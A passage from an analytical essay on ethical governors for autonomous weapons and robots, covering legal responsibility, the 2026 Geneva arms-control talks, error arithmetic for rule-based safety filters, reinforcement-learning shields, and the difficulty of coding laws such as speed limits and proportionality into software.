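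Lucas thinks existing law is enough. A machine has no beliefs or intentions, so it cannot commit a war crime, but courts can already punish people and organisations for recklessness or criminal negligence in designing, making or using one. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch agrees that a machine cannot commit a crime but concludes that existing law is not enough. The law holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, so if a machine cannot commit a crime, its commander cannot be held responsible on that basis.

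Military doctrine gives commanders a broader responsibility than criminal law does. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) quote Australian doctrine, under which a commander has "responsibility, authority and accountability". They argue that as robots become more autonomous, people will shift from controlling to commanding them. Their model is *mission command*, in which a leader sets the purpose, constraints and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates with the rest.

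Holding the commander responsible keeps a person answerable for every mission. But a machine, unlike a human subordinate who commits a crime, is not answerable for what it does, so the commander bears all the blame while having less control than before. Sparrow asks whether that is fair. If the commander accepts responsibility in advance, as operators do with Arkin's advisor, that establishes who will take the blame but not that they deserve it.

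A governor with written rules does narrow the responsibility gap. Investigators can find out who approved the list of rules if a drone bombs a funeral because none covered cemeteries, or who set the threshold if it fires after a weak identification. Blame is hardest to assign when everybody was careful and the estimate was still wrong. Better technology would make these cases rarer, but it would also make each one harder to blame on anybody, because it is reasonable to rely on a machine with an excellent record. However, careful armies already kill civilians by honest mistake, and international law holds states responsible for what their armed forces do. State responsibility may be the most anyone can ask for here too, at least for compensation.

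Several of these objections are much weaker if the governor only adds a check to a human decision, as when a commander must approve every attack and the governor can only stop it. A person then deliberates about each killing, has reasons for it and answers for it, and a false alarm stops a lawful strike. Matthias, however, calls the human in the loop a diversion, because that person has no incentive to contradict the machine. Waiting for approval would also make some weapons useless, such as a robot that detects a muzzle flash and returns fire within a tenth of a second. Matthias's point about incentives also applies to the added check, since a commander who expects the governor to catch unlawful strikes may look less carefully for them.

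### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. At its Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a mid-conference tally by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, suggests that most members agreed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

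The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on reports by Politico and NPR to describe how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers such as the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks about them. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

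The supporters of a treaty gave way step by step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
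| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument "by consensus", and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

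This is a small advance on the group's previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" a set of *elements* of an instrument (CCW, 2025). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that states which want such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.

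Russia's position resembles that of Lucas, who in 2013 called proposals for a ban premature and unenforceable and preferred codes of good practice that developers and users agree on. But Lucas would also require proof that a machine complies with the law at least as well as people do, and the fact that the law already applies to a weapon does not show that the weapon can follow it.

A future agreement could treat the two military designs differently. The provisional wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A drone with Arkin's governor would fit that description, but the naval vehicles that Brutzman and colleagues describe, which wait for a person's approval, probably would not. The ICRC wants any rules to preserve "meaningful human control", but Hepworth and colleagues note that the GGE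 now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It is unclear whether an officer who approves a list of constraints before launch, and nothing afterward, would be exercising either.

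## How prediction errors pass through a correct rule

A governor can miss a violation because no rule covers it or because the software gets the facts wrong, and some simple arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let c be the coverage. Let s be the detection rate, the share of covered violations for which the software reports the facts that trigger the rule. The governor stops an impermissible action only when a rule covers it and the software detects those facts. It therefore stops a share c × s of impermissible actions and lets through about

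1 − c × s

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them impermissible. The rules cover 90% of the impermissible actions, the software detects 95% of those, and the governor wrongly blocks 5% of the permissible actions. On these invented figures, about 7 impermissible actions get through (50 × 0.145) and the governor blocks about 47 permissible ones (950 × 0.05). With perfect detection, 5 impermissible actions would still get through because no rule covers them. With complete rules and the same detection rate, 2.5 would get through because the software would miss some of the facts.

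Better rules would help more than better sensors here, because coverage is lower than detection. With 99% coverage and 70% detection, better sensors would help more. The formula is approximate because a governor sometimes stops an uncovered violation by accident, when a misread fact triggers a rule that doesn't apply. If this happened as often as other false alarms, it would stop one in twenty of the 5 uncovered violations, which hardly changes the total.

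Designers will usually measure the detection rate on a general set of test cases. Multiplying that rate by coverage assumes that the two are independent, which they probably aren't. People who write rules and people who collect training images both tend to think first of ordinary cases, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof, and to overlook a clinic in a school basement. This has a limited effect on the result. If the software detects the relevant facts for 95% of all impermissible actions, between 5 and 7.5 of the 50 get through, however coverage and detection are related.

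Repeated errors are a bigger problem. Software that mistakes an unmarked clinic for a barracks will probably do so on every pass and on every drone that runs it. An average error rate doesn't show whether seven missed violations were unrelated or all involved the same clinic.

Frequent false alarms also give operators who know about them a good reason to override the governor, even when a block is correct. The governor in the example blocks about 90 actions, more than half of which are permissible. If only 5 of the 1,000 proposals were impermissible, more than nine in ten blocks would be mistakes.

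### What a threshold implies

Designers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the certainty threshold. Suppose a more sensitive setting raises detection from 95% to 99% but triples the false-alarm rate to 15%. Missed violations fall by 1.8, from 7.25 to 5.45, while false alarms rise by 95, from 47.5 to 142.5. The change is worthwhile only if a missed violation is at least 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Reducing missed violations much below 5 would require blocking actions almost indiscriminately.

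The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a single action. Let p be the probability that the action is impermissible, M the cost of a missed violation and F the cost of a false alarm. Permitting the action has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If blocking a permissible action is as bad as allowing an impermissible one, the governor should block any action that is more likely than not to be impermissible. If allowing an impermissible action is 99 times as bad as blocking a permissible one, the governor should block any action with more than a 1% chance of being impermissible.

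The formula can also show what moral judgement a threshold implies. If an armed robot must be 99% sure that a person is a combatant before attacking, the threshold implies that one wrongful killing is as bad as 99 missed chances to attack a combatant. A 90% threshold lowers that ratio to nine to one. In the diabetic patient's case, if refusing sugar when glucose is low is 20 times as bad as giving an unnecessary snack, the robot should give the snack once the chance of low glucose passes 1 in 21, or about 5%.

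Any threshold below 100% implicitly weighs a civilian's death against a lost military opportunity, a comparison many people would refuse to make. A threshold of 100% would avoid this comparison, but the robot would never fire. It seems better for whoever sets the threshold to know what ratio they have chosen between the two harms.

The formula needs the probability for the case at hand, which can be very different from a detector's accuracy in tests. Suppose a detector correctly labels 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians, and is used on a crowd of 1,000 people that includes 50 combatants. On average, it labels 47.5 combatants and 47.5 civilians as combatants, so a person it labels a combatant is a civilian half the time. If the perception software gave Arkin's governor a certainty of 0.95 because that was the detector's test accuracy, the strike would pass a 95% threshold, and the target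 would be a civilian in half of such cases even though the rule and the comparison were both correct.

### One category out

Arkin's necessity table, which sets how much collateral damage a target's importance can justify, is small enough to check every possible error. Each level of military necessity from 1 to 4 has exactly one boundary between allowed and blocked:

| Military necessity | Most damage allowed | Least damage blocked |
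|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Low |
| 2 | Low | Medium |
| 3 | Medium | High |
| 4 | Medium | High |
| 5 | High | Nothing blocked |

When the damage estimate is off by one category, the verdict changes only if the true and estimated categories fall on opposite sides of the boundary between permitted and blocked strikes. Suppose a strike on a level 2 target would do medium damage. If the estimator predicts low damage, the governor permits a strike it should have blocked. If the true damage is low and the estimator predicts medium, the governor blocks a permissible strike. Confusing medium with high damage doesn't change the verdict at this level, because the governor blocks the strike either way. Across the whole table, 4 of the 15 possible one-category underestimates lead the governor to permit a strike it should block, as do 5 of the 10 possible two-category underestimates.

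At level 5, no error in the damage estimate changes the verdict, because the table permits any amount of damage. An error in the necessity rating can also do harm. Rating a level 3 target as 4 changes nothing, since the rows are identical, but rating a level 4 target as 5 removes the limit on damage.

The prototype's search probably makes harmful errors more common, though a count of the possible kinds of error does not show how often they would occur. The search keeps the release position with the lowest estimated harm, so it favours positions whose harm the estimator has underestimated. Suppose ten positions would all cause medium damage, and the estimator has an independent 5% chance of calling the damage low for each one. The chance that at least one is wrongly rated acceptable for a level 2 target is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the search would then pick a wrongly rated position.

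Real errors would overlap more than this, because an estimator that misses a family in a courtyard will probably miss them from every position. So 40% is probably too high. But any system that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, including Winfield's consequence engine, has the same bias, and the bias grows as the system considers more actions.

### A risk score for a robot arm

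The robot-arm governor built by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut has about the simplest rule possible, a threshold on a risk score, so nearly everything depends on the estimate. Its language model outputs p, the probability that a task is unacceptable, and the governor converts p into the score:

risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − m) + 0.2 × V

Here m is the larger of the two predicted probabilities, that the action is acceptable and that it is unacceptable, so 1 − m is highest when the prediction is least certain. V is the variance of the two probabilities.

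The last two terms are there to account for uncertainty, but the variance term works in the wrong direction. Variance measures how far apart the two probabilities are, so it is zero when the model is split evenly and grows as the model becomes more certain. These are the scores for five values of p, using the sample variance, which fits the range of scores in the paper:

| p | 0.6 × p | Uncertainty term | Variance term | Risk score |
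|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The two terms nearly cancel out, together adding between 0.075 and 0.1 whatever the value of p. The score always rises with p, so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on p. For example, a threshold of 0.4 blocks any task with a p of at least 50%. The designers could delete both terms, adjust the threshold and get exactly the same verdicts.

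In its test, the model missed 33% of the unacceptable actions and flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. Nearly half of the test sentences (1,285 of 2,782) described something unacceptable, probably a much higher share than a working robot arm would encounter. If the same error rates applied to 1,000 tasks of which 50 were unacceptable, the governor would let through about 16 of the 50 and stop about 206 of the 950 acceptable tasks.

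Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe their governor as a conservative safety filter. A conservative filter should miss few violations and raise many false alarms, but this one misses violations at a higher rate than it raises false alarms. Lowering the threshold would normally correct that, but it probably wouldn't help much here because the model is too confident.

The evidence for this is the *loss*, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. During training, the loss fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on held-out examples. Assigning a probability of 50% to every sentence would have given a loss of 0.69, so the trained model did worse on this measure than constant 50% predictions, even though it classified almost three-quarters of the sentences correctly. Its wrong predictions tended to be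 highly confident. Its risk scores also clustered around 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.65 to 0.70, close to the lowest and highest possible values, so moving the threshold between those clusters would change few verdicts. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting and suggest more varied data and stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training examples.

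### Shields

Other researchers try to give guarantees about risk instead of a score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for software that learns by trial and error. Engineers state a safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what must always or never happen, and a program computes the shield from it. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies shielding as runtime enforcement, the family of methods that includes the care robot's enforcer.

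*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a modern shield, which needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. For every action in every state, a program calculates the risk, which is the probability of eventually breaking the safety requirement if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is no higher than a threshold. It can either give the system a list of permitted actions or check the system's choice and replace it if it is unsafe, much as Arkin's lethality permitter does. If every action is too risky, the shield falls back on the least risky one.

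Pranger and Könighofer tested this in a grid world where an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents rarely fell in. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second test, only the shielded agent learned to reliably avoid an adversary.

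The model in these tests was exactly right because software generated it from the game. In other settings, people have to build the model and can get it wrong. A shield that assumes a 10% chance of slipping will permit the wrong actions on a floor where the chance is 20%. A shield also enforces only the requirement that engineers wrote down, so a robot with a perfect shield against lava can still run into people.

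### How small risks accumulate

A low risk at each step can add up to a high risk over a whole task. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that if a shield permits only actions with a risk of at most r, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is no more than

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a limit of 1% per step, this comes to about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep the total below 1% over 100 steps, the limit per step has to be about 0.01%.

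The proof assumes that the system perceives its state perfectly, starts in a safe state, and never reaches one where the shield permits no action. The 63% is an upper limit, and many systems would do far better. But Scarbro and colleagues construct a simple case in which a shielded system reaches the limit exactly, so no lower figure holds for every system. Having the shield look further ahead doesn't improve the guarantee.

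The governor at the start of this section misses 14.5% of impermissible proposals. If its errors are independent, the same arithmetic gives a 79% chance that it misses at least one of ten such proposals.

Many shields don't provide even this guarantee. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines a common type that compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it is much riskier. Such a shield can permit two slightly risky actions at different times whose combined risk exceeds the overall limit. It can also permit a very dangerous action when every alternative is nearly as dangerous. Pranger and Könighofer's fallback has a similar weakness. It keeps the system from getting stuck by allowing the least risky action, but that action may still be well over the threshold.

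Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield for this kind of safety can be both safe and *maximally permissive*, which means never interfering with a system that is already safe enough. Suppose the overall limit on the risk of disaster is 50%, and a robot is equally likely to enter either of two rooms. Each room contains a harmless action and one that is certain to cause disaster. A robot that would take the dangerous action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit, while a robot that would take it in both has a risk of 100%. The shield can't tell these robots apart because it observes only the room the robot is in. To be safe, it must always block the dangerous action in at least one room, but this interferes with a robot that would take the dangerous action only in that room and was therefore within the limit.

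Nobody would accept a 50% risk of disaster, but the same problem arises at lower limits. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what the system has already done and on what it would have done if things had gone differently. One of the shields that Heck and colleagues propose tracks the risk so far and permits only the safest actions once that risk reaches the limit, but its safety guarantee is weak. They can also build shields that have a strong guarantee and become more permissive as they process records of past behaviour, but these may need a very large number of records.

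Arkin's ethical governor assesses each strike separately, so a hundred strikes that each carry a tolerable risk to civilians would all pass, however large their combined risk. *Mechanical Conscience* addresses this weakness by keeping a running total.

### Acting on a set of possibilities

Shield designers usually assume that the system's state is known. Scarbro and colleagues mainly aim to drop this assumption. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline (five categories) and which way it is pointing (three categories), which gives 15 possible states.

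Their *conformal shield* replaces the network's single best guess with a set of guesses. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses separate images with known answers to work out how large each set must be to include the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set. If the network's best guess is that the aircraft is on the centreline, but the set also includes a position far to the left, the shield rules out a left turn.

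The 95% figure holds only if new images come from the same mix of situations as the ones used for calibration. A shield undermines this assumption because it changes how the aircraft moves and therefore which positions it reaches. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images at random positions. They suggest collecting new ones with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this for future work. They also acknowledge that they have not proved the guarantee they want, which is that a permitted action is very likely to be safe under imperfect perception. Their theorem about accumulated risk covers only perfect perception.

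They tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft, with 5,500 images. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures but also enlarged the sets, so the shield more often had no action to permit. The aircraft completed its run more often at 95% than with an ordinary shield that used the network's best guess, but less often at the higher levels because it kept getting stuck.

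Getting stuck is a form of false alarm, and how much it matters depends on whether the system can safely do nothing. An aircraft can usually stop and call someone, and Arkin's drone can hold fire or manoeuvre for a better look. But for a care robot that can't tell whether a patient needs sugar, waiting may be the most dangerous choice.

### Putting bounds on the errors

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with how often the perception software makes each kind of mistake. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a system that can't observe its true state directly. The system receives observations that may be wrong and uses them to update a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. The update depends on error rates, such as how often the software reports "centre" when the aircraft is really on the left.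 Designers have to estimate these rates from limited test data, so Scarbro and Mangal give each one a range instead of a single value.

Their worked example has two states and an action that is safe only in the first. The system believes that the probability of being in the first state is between 40% and 60%. It then receives an observation that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in the first state and 20% to 40% of the time in the second. In the worst case for safety, the updated probability of the first state is

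(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

In the best case, it is 87%. The shield uses the worst case, so it blocks the action if the certainty threshold is 60%. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 73% and permit the action.

This method does come with a proof for imperfect perception. If β is the certainty threshold and γ is the lowest probability that a safe action keeps the system safe for one more step, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

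(β × γ)ᴴ

The guarantee holds only if the designers know exactly how the system responds to each action and the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. Designers can be more confident of the second condition if they widen the ranges, but this makes the shield more restrictive.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as tasks get longer. In the taxiing test, γ was 1 and each run lasted 20 steps, so a threshold of 95% guaranteed only a 36% chance of staying safe, though 66% of the runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing a 90% chance over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 99.5%, and a shield that strict might permit almost no actions.

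Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields over 200 simulated runs each. The taxiing task used error rates from a real perception system. In the obstacle task, a robot crossed a grid with 50 states but received only three different observations. The table shows each shield at the threshold that produced the most completed runs:

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
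| Taxiing | Latest observation only | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Taxiing | Belief with single error rates | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Taxiing | Belief with ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | Latest observation only | 12.5% | 78% | 9.5% |
| Obstacles | Belief with single error rates | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Obstacles | Belief with ranges | 20.5% | 48.5% | 31% |

In both tasks, using ranges instead of single error rates prevented about 10 failures per 100 runs but caused about 20 more runs to get stuck. Ranges are therefore the better choice if a failure is more than about twice as bad as getting stuck, which is surely true of an aircraft leaving the taxiway. But a parked aircraft never leaves the taxiway, and on the taxiing figures, staying parked is better than using any of these shields if a failure is more than about three times as bad as getting stuck. The interval shield is the best option for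 taxiing only if a failure is between about two and three times as bad as getting stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal attribute many of the remaining failures to images that leave several positions plausible, and a shield can't supply information that the camera did not capture. Elaborate shields add little when observations are good. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations nearly identified the true state, and every shield they could run completed at least 97% of its runs at its best setting. In a fourth task, a robot had to manage its fuel without being able to read the gauge, and the simple shield that used only the latest observation completed 97% of runs. A shield that tracked beliefs could avoid every failure only by getting stuck in 84% of runs.

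They also tried the earlier conformal shield on the taxiing task, using simulated images. At its strictest setting, it failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed 2%. At its most permissive, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. On the same images, the interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield ignores earlier observations and how likely each state in the set is, so an unlikely state can rule out an action as easily as a likely one.

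The interval shield is much slower, however, taking about 83 milliseconds per decision in the taxiing task, compared with 9 microseconds for the belief shield with single error rates. Scarbro and Mangal could not run it on the pole and fuel tasks, which have 82 and 344 states. A model of a street or a battlefield would need far more states, unless designers could simplify it without losing the facts that matter.

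Both methods also need test data with known correct answers. Engineers can measure an aircraft's position, but it is much harder to establish whether a person in a photograph was a combatant. In war, an enemy also has a reason to make the data misleading. When the enemy in the naval decoy case makes a hospital ship emit a warship's signals, the error rate for hospital ships rises to nearly 100%, whatever it was in testing. A shield with ranges based on hospital ships that weren't emitting false signals would then calculate a high worst-case probability that the target was a warship, and permit the attack.

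## Whether moral and legal rules can be written for a machine

Even a governor that always had its facts right would need rules, and somebody would have to turn laws and moral principles into code. A speed limit looks like the easiest case, because the software only has to compare the car's speed with the legal limit.

### Coding a speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether a traffic law can be written as code. They gave 52 programmers the same record of a Toyota Prius's speed over an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits, and each wrote a program to issue mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

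The programmers, computer science students at West Point, had two weeks for the task. One group had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), a third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

The programmers had to decide how to count offences and how much speeding to tolerate, both of which the law leaves open. A police officer usually takes a single reading, but the car's sensor took them continuously, so a minute of speeding could be one offence or dozens. Officers also usually let drivers exceed the limit by 5 to 10 miles per hour, and the Prius went over the limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers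 whether they would want to drive under their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree only if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

The range of results somewhat overstates the problem for a governor. A governor that limits a car's speed doesn't have to count offences, so much of the disagreement would disappear. But it needs a tolerance, and a mistake there matters more than it does for a ticket. A driver ticketed while rushing someone to hospital can explain this to a court, whereas a governor would already have slowed the car. For this sort of reason, Hartzog considered perfect prevention even more worrying than perfect enforcement.

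In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that officials would be lenient. They propose that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human discretion in another. For an ethical governor, that probably means letting people override it.

Rules with terms such as "excessive harm" or "near a cultural landmark" should produce even more disagreement, because programmers have to choose the limit itself as well as the tolerance around it. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found the same problem in the regulation of tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers work. The regulation is often unclear, so programmers decide what is legal. The paper suggests that legislators could make the algorithm the official law. The code would then match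 the law exactly, but any bugs in it would also be legally binding.

### Lawyers and clear definitions

Shay and her colleagues recommended careful specifications and testing. Many people would also put a lawyer on the team, an idea that Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested in *Code-ifying the Law*. They asked 15 teams to turn an excerpt from US bankruptcy law into software that would tell users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even with a law student on the team, most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice.

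The participants were law students working to a short deadline, so this doesn't show that an experienced team would fail. The tendency to be too strict still matters, because extra strictness protects civilians when the rule is about when a drone may fire, but denies people care they are entitled to when the rule is about who qualifies for it.

Even a clear definition doesn't settle everything about how a machine should apply a rule. Baseball's rulebook uses home plate and the batter's body to define the strike zone, the space a pitch must cross to count as a strike if the batter doesn't swing. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) examines how Major League Baseball automated the zone. The league had 12 high-speed cameras to track the ball and the players, yet it took seven years to settle on a system, and that system enforces a different zone from the rulebook's. Umpires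 had never enforced the rulebook zone exactly, and the league also had to consider technical feasibility, business interests and how players would adapt. In a 2024 survey, only 8% of players and coaches wanted the machine to make every call, while 54% preferred to have umpires make the calls and let teams challenge some of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation, and that its makers should study how people experience it. This works for baseball because the league has the authority to change its own rules. An engineer who codes the laws of war has no authority to change them, so a difference between the code and the law is still an error, even if soldiers like the result.

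### Proportionality has no common unit

The rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage, sets no numerical threshold. Software can estimate the harm in deaths, injuries and damaged buildings. Military advantage consists of ground gained and enemy forces weakened, and their value depends on the commander's plans. Destroying one tank may matter little unless it is blocking a road needed for an offensive.

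The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) considers the comparison philosophically intractable in a paper on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*. Even the harms are hard to add together. It is unclear, for example, whether maiming five people is better or worse than killing one. A coded threshold also has to draw a precise line, but we would doubt the sanity of anyone who said that making seven families homeless to save a life was acceptable and making eight homeless was not.

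Sorting advantage and damage into categories, as Arkin's table does, does not help much. J. D. Wright proposed a simpler table with three levels for each. Zając points out that people who once argued about "excessive" would now argue about "moderate" and "substantial".

Lawyers cope with the vagueness by treating only clear cases as violations, so an attack that reasonable people could disagree about is usually lawful. The legal scholar Adil Haque would reverse this for ethical purposes and forbid any attack that harms civilians unless it is clearly proportionate. A programmer has to choose one of these defaults, and the choice may affect more strikes than exactly where any threshold is set, because most hard cases fall in the grey area.

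### Zając's division of labour

Zając thinks a weapon can comply with the rule without making the whole judgement itself. Following Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, he divides the test into three parts:

1. Estimate the collateral damage.
2. Assess the military advantage.
3. Decide whether the damage would be excessive.

Software could do the first part, because predicting what a bomb will do to a building is "physics, not ethics", and military staffs already use software for it. Indirect harm is harder to predict. If a strike on a bridge also cuts off a city's electricity, some people may die because they cannot call an ambulance. Zając insists on counting these deaths, and would give the weapon a database of power plants, waterworks and similar sites so that it could avoid hitting them.

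He leaves the other two parts to people, because he thinks they require a detailed understanding of society and ethics that software without human-level intelligence lacks. Better software could weaken that reason, but it would not create a common unit. His main claim is that people can make these judgements before the attack, in one of three ways.

The simplest approach is to use the weapons only where there are no civilians, as in most air and naval combat and some deserts and jungles. For a strike on a particular target, a commander could set the maximum acceptable harm beforehand, and the weapon would call off the attack if its estimate exceeded that limit. The limit would need an expiry time because a target's military value can change. A railway line will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

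The third and most controversial way is for commanders to decide, every few days, how many civilian lives they would accept for destroying any target of a given class, such as a tank in one sector of the front. The weapon would find the tanks itself. It would ignore any extra advantage from a particular tank's position, so Zając expects it to be more cautious than a human soldier.

He answers several objections to price tags:

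- **The value of a target changes.** Marcus Wagner argues that nobody can know in advance what destroying a radar station will be worth at a given moment. Zając replies that commanders can know it a few hours ahead, and that otherwise nobody could use artillery or torpedoes, which take time to arrive.
- **No target is worth a definite number of civilians.** Louise Doswald-Beck makes this objection about factories. Zając agrees that a figure such as 241 would be absurd, but says that reasonable people can set bounds. In most circumstances, killing one civilian to destroy a tank is not excessive, and killing a hundred is.
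- **The judgement becomes mere arithmetic.** Amoroso worries that a price tag leaves out differences between civilians, such as children and adults, and indirect harm. Zając rejects ranking civilians' lives, and says that staffs have to identify critical infrastructure in advance anyway.
- **A formula is inhuman.** He compares it to triage and to the distribution of COVID vaccines, where most people would rather have a carefully designed formula than a local doctor's intuition.

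The reply about bounds seems right, and it is enough to rule out the worst attacks. The reply about timing is weaker. A shell lands within minutes, while the value assigned to a target might be several days old. Human pilots do follow limits that commanders set hours earlier, but those limits apply to one chosen target, not to every tank the pilot can find.

Like Arkin's governor, price tags apply to each strike separately, so a limit of two civilians per tank would allow 100 civilian deaths in strikes on 50 tanks. Zając himself quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Protocols, which says that a concerted attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". Commanders could fix this fairly easily by adding a limit for the whole operation.

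### Weights from simulated command

Zając wants people to set the relative weights of harm and advantage. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way for software to calculate such weights. A commander would use simulations to explore far more options than a person could review. People would design the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the best options afterwards. During the simulations, the software would need a weight for each ethical attribute to combine their scores.

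Their idea is that an attribute deserves more weight if it carries more information, which they measure from how its variance differs between courses of action. They illustrate this with an autonomous weapon in two invented scenarios. The table shows the average score for each attribute, with the variance in brackets:

| Scenario | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
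| 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The first method converts each attribute's variances into shares. For force protection, these are 7 / 9.5 = 0.74 and 2.5 / 9.5 = 0.26, and for proportionality they are 0.2 and 0.8. It then calculates the entropy of the shares,

E = −Σ p ln p

which comes to 0.576 for force protection and 0.500 for proportionality. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46. The second method gives an attribute more weight the further its shares are from what a human expert expected. The third compares each attribute's entropy with that of the others. The software multiplies the average scores by the weights, and the scenario with the higher total is the one in which using the weapon looks better:

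| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from expert's expectation | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The preferred scenario depends on the method, and none of the methods works quite as intended. Akay and colleagues say that an attribute should get less weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. But entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so their formula gives such an attribute the most weight. Subtracting each entropy from its maximum, ln 2, would fit their premise. The weights would then be about 0.38 and 0.62, and scenario 2 would be preferred, 9.2 to 8.2.

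The second method measures how wrong the expert was. If the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality exactly, proportionality would have had a weight of zero. When there are only two attributes, the third method can't distinguish between them, because its formula gives both the same value, E₁ + E₂ − 1, whatever the data.

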